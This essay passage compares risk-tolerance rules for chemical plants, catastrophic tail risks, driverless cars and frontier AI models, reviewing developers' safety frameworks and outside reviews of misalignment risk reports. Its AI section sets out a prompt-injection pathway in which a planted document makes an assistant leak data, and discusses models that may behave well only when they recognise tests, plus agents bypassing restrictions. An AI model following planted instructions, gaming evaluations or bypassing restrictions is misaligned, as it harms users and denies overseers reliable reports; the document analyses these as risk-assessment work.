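A company wants to build a chemical plant near a town of 1,000 people and has two designs. Once in 50,000 years, Design A would have an accident that kills 10 residents, and the wind would determine which 10. Once in 10 million years, Design B would have an accident that kills everyone in town. The table applies four kinds of rule to these designs and shows the fixed limit in two forms.

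| Rule | Design A | Design B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit: one fatal accident in 100,000 years, whatever its size | Twice the limit | One hundredth of the limit | B |
| Fixed limit: the Dutch line | Twice the limit | 100 times the limit | Neither, but A is closer |
| British limits with ALARP | Within the limits | Within the limits | Either, with all reasonable safeguards |
| Lowest expected loss | One death per 5,000 years | One death per 10,000 years | B |
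| Bar on ruinous outcomes | Allowed | Barred if losing the whole town counts as ruin | A |

The two fixed limits favor opposite designs, so the important choice is how strongly the limit depends on severity.

ALARP and expected loss can also lead to different decisions about safeguards. Suppose a £15,000 device would halve the accident rate of design A, preventing 0.004 deaths on average over 40 years. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £8,000. A company that minimized expected loss would not buy the device, because it costs more than that. Under ALARP, the company would have to buy it unless a cost about twice the benefit counted as grossly disproportionate.

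If the same £15,000 paid for a single design change at 1,000 such plants, the benefit would be £8 million, and either rule would require the change. Both rules therefore require more safety at larger scale without a new limit.

A small chance of error in the safety analysis can reverse the preference for design B on expected loss. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument for either design is wrong, in which case its accident would happen once in 1,000 years. This adds one accident per million years to each design's expected rate. Design A's expected deaths rise by only 5 percent, but design B's rise elevenfold and become about five times those of design A. A regulator who allows for mistakes in the analysis can therefore prefer design A without giving large accidents any extra weight.

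### Ruin and repeated risk

The prohibition on ruinous outcomes depends on the difference between losses that people can recover from and losses that they cannot. After a crash, an airline can pay compensation, correct the fault and keep flying. A society that loses its ability to recover cannot make up for the loss later.

The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb and his colleagues are among the best-known advocates of such a bar. They argue that if people keep taking a risk of ruin, however small, ruin eventually becomes almost certain. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 gives a 1 percent chance of ruin over a century and a 63 percent chance over 10,000 years. Averaging over possible outcomes hides this, because gains in the lucky outcomes cannot help a society that has been destroyed.

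This is the best argument for a tolerance that tightens with time. If a society halved its yearly risk every century, starting at 1 in 10,000, the risk would be about 1 percent in the first century, 0.5 percent in the second and so on. The total risk would stay below about 2 percent however long the society lasted.

HSE makes a related point about rules that only compare costs and benefits. It believes society finds some risks unacceptable, "however small the likelihood of the risk being realised", because their consequences are too extreme.

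Critics of the bar object that almost any activity could conceivably lead to ruin, so banning everything with a nonzero probability of ruin would rule out nearly everything. Rejecting a technology can also be dangerous, for instance if it could have prevented a pandemic. Advocates can answer that the bar should apply only to harm that is irreversible and can spread without a natural limit, which would exclude an ordinary plane crash and probably most industrial accidents.

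Applying the bar also requires deciding whose ruin counts. Design B would destroy the town but not the country, so residents and the national government could apply the same bar and reach opposite decisions. The case for the bar is strongest when nobody could escape the damage and there is at least a credible way for it to happen.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion mathematically. Under his "dismal theorem", the expected loss from some catastrophes has no limit, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. In a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) explains the theorem with a simplified model and then disputes its importance.

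The model measures welfare by consumption, the goods and services people use. It assumes that losses hurt more as people get poorer, at a rate set by a risk-aversion parameter γ, which is greater than 1. Near zero consumption, each halving multiplies the loss of welfare by 2^(γ−1). If the distribution of collapses has tail index α, each halving also multiplies the probability of falling that far by 2^(−α). The expected loss is finite only if the probability shrinks faster than the loss grows:

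γ − 1 < α

With γ = 3, for example, the tail index must be greater than 2, so a finite average monetary loss doesn't guarantee a finite average welfare loss.

Nordhaus uses building near an earthquake fault to show what an infinite expected loss would mean for policy. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in 100 years might keep buildings 100 meters from the fault. As they account for rarer earthquakes, the best distance usually rises a little and then levels off. Under the dismal theorem, it might rise to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, and keep growing without limit.

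Weitzman's main application was climate change. For illustration, he assumed that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide had a 5 percent chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He argued that analysts who ignored such possibilities should have to explain why they did not matter.

Nordhaus replies that the theorem needs extreme assumptions. In the model, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were one in 10^1,000,000, because zero consumption is treated as infinitely bad. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be extremely expensive. He also objects to Weitzman's climate figures, which average the extreme estimates from 22 studies instead of combining the studies' data. Nordhaus calculates from ice cores that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is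 unlikely to exceed about 12°C, and a firm upper limit would make the expected loss finite.

He also examined economic collapses in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. For drops in output of more than about 15 percent, the tail index was about 4.2, so the theorem would apply only if γ exceeded 5.2. Nordhaus thinks people's behavior normally suggests a γ below 4.

That evidence is weaker for the worst collapses, which matter most here. For drops of more than 70 percent, the tail index was only 2.4, with a standard error of at least 0.75, so a γ of about 3.4 would be enough. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia. National collapses may also be a poor guide to a global one, because a single country can receive aid from others.

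Nordhaus argues persuasively that expected loss is not normally infinite. He still concludes that analysts must watch for rare catastrophes, since a finite expected loss can depend heavily on them. When the expected loss keeps changing as analysts include rarer events, a limit line has an advantage over Evans and Verlander's rule, because analysts can apply it to each size of accident without calculating a total.

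### Safer than a human driver

Many companies and officials compare the risk of driverless cars with that of human driving instead of setting an absolute limit. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces this idea, called positive risk balance, to a German government ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human drivers.

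A risk tolerance based on how safely humans drive can tighten automatically. If better brakes and roads make human drivers safer, driverless cars have to improve too. But the comparison gets harder as human drivers become rare, so regulators would eventually need another standard.

Regulators also have to decide which human drivers to compare autonomous vehicles with. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Koopman (2024) adds in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* that 60-year-old drivers are about 3.5 times as safe as 16-year-olds. A company's cars could easily look much safer than the average driver because they are new and drive slowly on good roads.

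The benefit of one safety feature can also hide the harm from another, which Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose a company adds automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and then self-driving software, which causes some. The car may still be safer than the average older car, but it would be safer yet with the software turned off. Koopman and Widen cite a study of one automation feature that found an estimated 11 percent more crashes with the feature on than off, after adjustments.

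In one survey, respondents found self-driving cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but wanted a hundredfold improvement before they considered the risk broadly acceptable. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 5.6 times lower than its human benchmark, which would put it in the tolerable range.

#### Why a lower average may not be enough

Koopman and Widen accept positive risk balance as necessary but not as sufficient. A fleet might kill fewer people overall than human drivers do but more pedestrians, which would move risk from passengers to people who never chose to ride. It might also cause deaths by running red lights, and the law would not excuse a human driver for doing that, even one with an otherwise perfect record. And one faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes that earlier averages did not predict.

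In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman gives a deliberately extreme example in which driverless cars reduce American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public to reject this despite the 30,000 lives saved each year. He therefore wants cars to meet several minimum requirements separately, so that good performance on one cannot make up for failure on another.

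Defenders of the average can reply that removing the cars would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year, and public anger does not make those deaths less serious. It would be better to require the company to fix the software quickly, and perhaps to keep the cars away from schools until it does. Separate requirements are most useful when they force such repairs, and least useful when they keep a much safer system off the road over a minor violation.

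Koopman also argues for measuring deaths per person rather than per mile, because cheap rides could increase traffic. A limit per mile, however strict, does not directly control total deaths. If robotaxis had 20 percent fewer deaths per mile but people traveled 30 percent farther, total deaths would rise by 4 percent. Some of the new trips would be valuable, for instance to people who cannot drive, so the increase would not necessarily justify banning the cars.

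When cars share software, a larger fleet also makes a single failure more severe. Suppose a faulty update kills one person for every 1,000 cars before the company can stop the fleet. It would kill 10 people in a fleet of 10,000 cars and 1,000 people in a fleet of a million. Under a C/N² limit, the larger fleet could have such an update only one ten-thousandth as often, while a limit per mile would be the same for both fleets.

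### The case against a moving target

Defenders of fixed tolerances answer that a limit works only if manufacturers know it years in advance. An airliner or reactor takes many years to design and operates for decades. If the tolerated risk fell as sales rose, a design could become illegal because it sold well. Investors would have to guess the future limit, and owners might have to replace equipment that was acceptable when they bought it.

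They also warn that officials who can tighten a limit can loosen it. A regulator that reconsiders the limit every few years will face lobbying each time, often when companies are short of money or the government wants faster construction.

Recent events in Britain support this concern about flexible rules. The UK government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported complaints that disagreement over "reasonably practicable" encouraged excessive caution and raised costs. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* then recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. According to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, the review also proposed replacing the test of gross disproportion with a test of whether a safety measure is proportionate.

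That change could remove unnecessary work, but it could also weaken the requirement to spend more on safety than an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify. Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* reports that the prime minister accepted all the recommendations in principle and promised full implementation within two years. *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026), from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, confirms that the government has endorsed the report.

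A fixed number does not prevent loosening either, because the calculation can leave people out. If a plant in South Holland exceeds the Dutch line, the province recalculates the risk without the workers at certain neighboring hazardous sites, and the plant can then meet the same line. The province may have good reasons for this, since it wants to see the risk to nearby residents and requires the plant to keep those workers informed.

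Regulators could avoid much of the unpredictability by publishing a schedule in advance. For example, they could announce that the limit per vehicle will be ten times stricter for a fleet of 100,000 than for one of 10,000. Manufacturers could then design for the stricter limit from the start or decide to keep their fleets small. The schedule would work best for software, which companies can update, and worst for reactors, which are expensive to modify. It would also have to specify whether one company's limit depends on its competitors' growth.

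Such a schedule would not make the evidence easier to get. A larger fleet accumulates operating hours faster, but verifying the stricter limit takes proportionally more hours. If regulators allow the whole fleet one catastrophe in 25 years, verifying that limit with 99 percent confidence would take about 115 years without a catastrophe, whatever the fleet's size.

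## Risk thresholds for general-purpose AI models

A schedule of risk limits per vehicle works because regulators can count the vehicles and picture the worst crash. They can't do either for a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots and programming agents. One model can draft a contract, look for security flaws in software and operate other programs, and its developer can't list all its uses in advance.

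Most of the methods that work for narrower systems don't transfer to general-purpose models. EASA asks manufacturers to define the conditions in which a runway detector must work, but nobody can do that for a model that accepts any text. The worst possible harm is also harder to bound. The number of seats on an airliner limits the deaths on board in one crash, whereas a model that helped someone make a contagious pathogen could contribute to deaths worldwide.

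If people send a model a billion requests a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion requests will happen about once a day on average. Some users also look for failures on purpose. If a model's safeguards fail on one attempt in 10,000, and attempts are independent, a user who runs a program to make 10,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting past them at least once. The average failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to that user's chance of success.

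An aircraft part usually causes harm by breaking, but an AI model can also cause harm by working well, for instance by writing an effective cyberattack when asked. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, call this a competence-based hazard and expect such hazards to cause the larger harms. Ordinary measures such as accuracy mainly detect incompetence.

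### Borrowing a number from aviation or nuclear power

Some researchers want to set numerical limits for AI anyway. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discussed the idea in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They use "risk threshold" to mean a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

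A regulator could derive such a limit much as the British did for Concorde. Suppose a government will accept one AI-caused disaster per 10,000 years, where a disaster means at least 1,000 deaths. If 100 advanced models are in use and share this allowance equally, each model's limit is one such disaster per million years. That limit would tighten if more companies released models, and regulators would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

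No service record could show that a model meets this limit. Demonstrating it with 99 percent confidence would take 4.6 million model-years without a disaster, and developers often replace their models within a year or two. They would have to rely almost entirely on calculation to argue that a model meets the limit.

Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can't break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a nuclear plant, and that the network's behavior may change whenever the developer retrains it. They compare modeling such a network to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They still see aviation's assurance levels as a precedent for turning probabilities into standards, but the precedent is weaker than it seems because meeting an assurance level for airborne software doesn't establish the software's failure rate.

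### Probabilistic risk assessment on one harm pathway

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the method used for the nuclear estimates, to AI and built a workbook to guide assessors through it.

Assessors first look for hazards in what the model can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. They take one item at a time, such as knowledge of computer security, and ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They then consider combinations. For example, good reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network could together allow an attack that any two of them would not.

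Next, they connect each hazard to a possible harm. They can work forward from a capability or backward from a disaster, as in fault tree analysis. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that searches a company's files to answer employees' questions:

1. The assistant can take in documents from outside the company.
2. An attacker can therefore plant a document with hidden instructions.
3. The assistant adds the document to the files it searches.
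4. An employee later asks an ordinary question, and the assistant retrieves the document.
5. It follows the hidden instructions and sends sensitive data to the attacker.
6. People lose their privacy or money.

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, because the data can't support exact figures. The table uses such bands for each step of this pathway, with invented ranges to show how the arithmetic works.

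| Step | Assumed probability | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants a document within a year | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Incomplete records of past attacks |
| The assistant retrieves it | 1 in 10 to near certainty | Tests |
| The assistant follows the instructions | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Tests, if real attackers use similar tricks |
| No filter stops the message | 1 in 10 to near certainty | Tests |
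| The leak costs more than $10 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | A few comparable leaks and expert judgment |

Multiplying the low ends gives one such loss per billion years for each company, and multiplying the high ends gives one per 10,000 years. If 10,000 companies used the assistant, the estimate for all of them together would range from one loss per 100,000 years to one per year. The result is uncertain by a factor of 100,000 because the tenfold uncertainties in the individual steps multiply.

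The extremes are unlikely if the errors in the five steps are unrelated. If every value in each band is also equally likely on a logarithmic scale, 90 percent of the results fall within a range whose top is about 130 times its bottom. But if assessors underestimate attackers in general, they will probably err in the same direction at several steps.

Assessors rely on judgment instead of data mainly at the two ends of this pathway. Engineers can test how the assistant handles a planted document, but they have to estimate how many people will try to plant one and how much harm a stolen file will eventually cause. The reliance on judgment grows when harm spreads through society. For pathways such as false information that erodes trust in institutions, Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely mostly on structured expert judgment, supported by historical comparisons.

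Capability tests can show that a model is able to do something, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't, since the model might succeed with a better prompt or tool. Test results therefore set a lower bound on what the model can do, while a safety argument requires an upper bound.

The method is still useful for comparing safeguards. A new filter that stopped 99 percent of the remaining messages would cut the risk from this pathway by a factor of 100, whatever the other probabilities are. Assessors also have to write down their reasons for each estimate, so a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the whole analysis. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately cover many hazards in moderate depth rather than a few in great depth. Their workbook produces a report card of estimated risks, but someone else has to decide which risks are acceptable.

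### Limits in the EU code and developers' frameworks

The European Union leaves much of that decision to developers. The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

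For each of these risks, a developer must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It may add estimates of risk to these definitions. It must also leave a safety margin, explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and go ahead only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. The code requires estimates of probability and severity, but they can be expressed in words.

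The code therefore requires developers to set their own risk limits. A comparable aviation rule would let Boeing choose what probability of a crash to tolerate, provided it justified the choice to the regulator.

Developers' own frameworks also mostly set thresholds by capability. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before release, models that reach a "High" capability level need safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of such harm. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses "critical capability levels" and requires the company to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Neither version defines "sufficiently" or "acceptable" as a probability.

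xAI did publish numbers in August 2025. Its models were to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in a test of dangerous knowledge. This is easy to check, but it limits a test score rather than the probability of harm. One answer in 20 could be harmless if the answers are in any textbook, or far too many if one of them supplies the missing step for a weapon.

Anthropic introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. The company regularly publishes reports in which it argues that the risk from its models is low. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticized the new version for dropping the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility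 helps if the company set a threshold badly, but it also allows the company to relax a threshold when a product is ready.

None of these four companies' frameworks commits it to a maximum probability of catastrophe.

### Can outsiders confirm that a risk is low?

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is a good test of the verbal approach because outside experts reviewed it. One part covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The headings describe unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from unnoticed pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

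Readers can interpret such words very differently. Someone who takes the first phrase to mean 1 percent and the second to mean 70 percent will calculate a 0.3 percent chance of misalignment that goes unmitigated. Someone who takes them to mean 10 and 55 percent will get 4.5 percent, which is 15 times as high. Neither figure is the probability of a catastrophe, because the model would also need the ability and opportunity to cause one.

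Anthropic supports the first claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the new models, and direct tests of their behavior. These may not be independent, because a model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, raised this as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report in March.

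A clean test result could be much weaker evidence of alignment if some models recognize the tests. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and the tests would expose 90 percent of misaligned models. After a clean result, the chance of misalignment falls to about 1 percent. If the tests expose only 30 percent of misaligned models because some recognize them, it falls only to about 7 percent.

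Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) returned to the question for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

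The last point is the most damaging, because an assessment that would probably have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model is weak evidence that this one is safe. The argument from limited capability is better supported for now, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

The reviewers also had limited access. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not redact anything. The reviewers concluded from examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

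METR had much more access for a second review, on the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for this kind of risk.

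Wider access made the conclusion better informed but harder for others to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

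Outsiders can therefore only partly confirm a claim of low risk. Independent experts agreed with the company, but the public can't repeat their work and has to trust their judgment. Aviation has a similar problem, but the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, while METR can only publish its opinion. METR's reach is growing, though, and it can now compare several companies, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

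Anthropic's ratings have also changed with new information. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security aspects of the report, notes that the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Any estimate that relied on the filters was wrong until someone checked them, and the FAA sets separate limits on this kind of hidden failure. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another lapse, in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

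### Perrier's model of sudden jumps

If the risk is judged low mainly because models can't yet do enough damage, that judgment depends heavily on how suddenly they could become able to. Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden change with scale among the limitations of its analysis. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that such jumps could produce heavy-tailed harm.

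The model has one control parameter, α (unrelated to the tail index), which might stand for the computing power used in training. Below a critical value, α_c, the system stays in a safe state and the loss Y is zero. Above it, the system moves to another state, and the loss grows with the distance past the threshold:

Y = (α − α_c)^(mp)

The exponent m describes how fast the system's state changes, and p how fast harm grows with that change. The formula leaves out a constant factor. Because α varies at random, the probability of a loss greater than y is:

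P(Y > y) = P(α > α_c + y^(1/(mp)))

In this model, a large loss is impossible unless α crosses the threshold, so a limit on the probability of crossing it also limits the probability of a catastrophe. A developer who knew the right parameter could monitor it and keep it well below the threshold.

The heavy tail is less certain because it depends on how α varies. Suppose mp is 2, so the loss is the square of z, the distance past the threshold. The table compares two distributions of z among systems that have crossed the threshold.

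| Loss | Distance needed | Chance if it is e^(−z) | Chance if it is 1/(1 + z)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 121 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10⁴³ | 1 in 10,201 |

Both cases use the same threshold, but only the second gives a Pareto-like tail. The threshold did not create that tail, since the distribution in the second case already had a power-law tail before anyone applied the model. Squaring then made the tail heavier, lowering its index from 2 to 1.

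The proof also has a gap. Perrier's theorem assumes that the distance past the threshold needed to produce a loss y shrinks to zero as y grows, but in the formula above that distance increases. It would shrink if harm were greatest just past the threshold and declined farther on, which is an odd assumption about AI risk. The paper's working example also lacks a real jump. Its stable state starts at zero at the threshold and rises with the square root of the distance, so the change is steep but continuous.

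Perrier calls this a toy model, presents no data on real systems and leaves open what α would measure. In the scaling research that the paper cites, a model's prediction error falls smoothly as computing power grows. Other researchers have reported sudden gains on particular tasks, but Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these came from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, if a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step task rises from 80 to 95 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11 to 60 percent.

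That explanation is only partly reassuring. An attacker usually needs every step to work, so steady progress in the underlying skill could still make an attack practical quite suddenly. That possibility is a good reason to leave a wide margin below a capability threshold, but it doesn't show that AI losses follow a Pareto distribution.

### Explicit limits or false precision?

People who favor numerical risk thresholds argue that every release implies a decision about acceptable risk, and that a number makes the decision visible. Lawmakers could debate whether a one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster is too high, which they can't do if the limit is only described as "low". Setting the limit in advance would also make it easier for a regulator to refuse a finished product, as it does in aviation.

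Opponents answer that nobody can support the numbers. In the example of the planted document, an analyst who made each of the five estimates three times too low would get a result 243 times too low. A company could then report a figure below the limit, and its precision would make a guess look like a measurement. The figure would also omit every pathway nobody had thought of.

Opponents of numerical limits are right about the weaknesses of single figures, but limits expressed in words have the same weaknesses, and these are harder to detect. It would be better to publish the whole range of estimated risk and require its upper end to meet the limit, as in the gRoMA certificate proposed for neural networks. An estimate between one in a billion and one in 10,000 would then fail a limit of one in a million. Many useful models might fail even if their real risk were small, so regulators would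 have to decide how much benefit to give up because of uncertainty alone.

#### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to base decisions mainly on those. They see regulators as the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, and think these thresholds could play a more direct role if risk estimates improve.

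Suppose that 10 groups a year try to make a certain weapon, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI. That is one success per century on average. If society will tolerate one every 50 years, a model may at most double each attempt's chance of success, to one in 500. The developer can test for this by measuring how much the model helps people with comparable tasks.

A capability threshold is only as good a substitute for a risk threshold as the assumptions behind it. If 100 groups try each year instead of 10, the same doubling means a success every five years. A company that publishes only its capability threshold does not disclose that assumption. A capability threshold also needs a test that can still distinguish between models. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too close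 to the top for the tests to show further progress. This may help explain why METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the models had crossed the warning threshold.

#### Data that could support risk estimates

Controlled trials could replace some of the guesswork about misuse. Researchers would give one group access to a model, withhold it from another and compare how the two groups perform on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. They would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent. Such a trial would measure how much the model helps, but not how many people would attempt the dangerous task.

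Developers could test their monitoring by planting harmful actions in the records of AI agents. If the monitors caught all 300 of 300 planted actions, developers could say with 95 percent confidence that the monitors miss fewer than 1 percent of actions like these. An independent team should choose the actions, since monitors may do much worse on tricks their designers did not expect.

Developers could also publish forecasts of events common enough to check, such as an agent bypassing a restriction during internal work. If a company gave 100 such events a 10 percent chance each and 30 happened, outsiders would have reason to distrust its estimates for rarer events too.

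Finally, companies could report all serious incidents, along with how much their AI models were used over the same period. Analysts could then estimate how likely each near miss was to become a disaster and add up these probabilities, as they do for nuclear plants. Nuclear analysts base their estimates on models of the plant's remaining safeguards. For AI incidents, experts would have to guess most of the probabilities at first.
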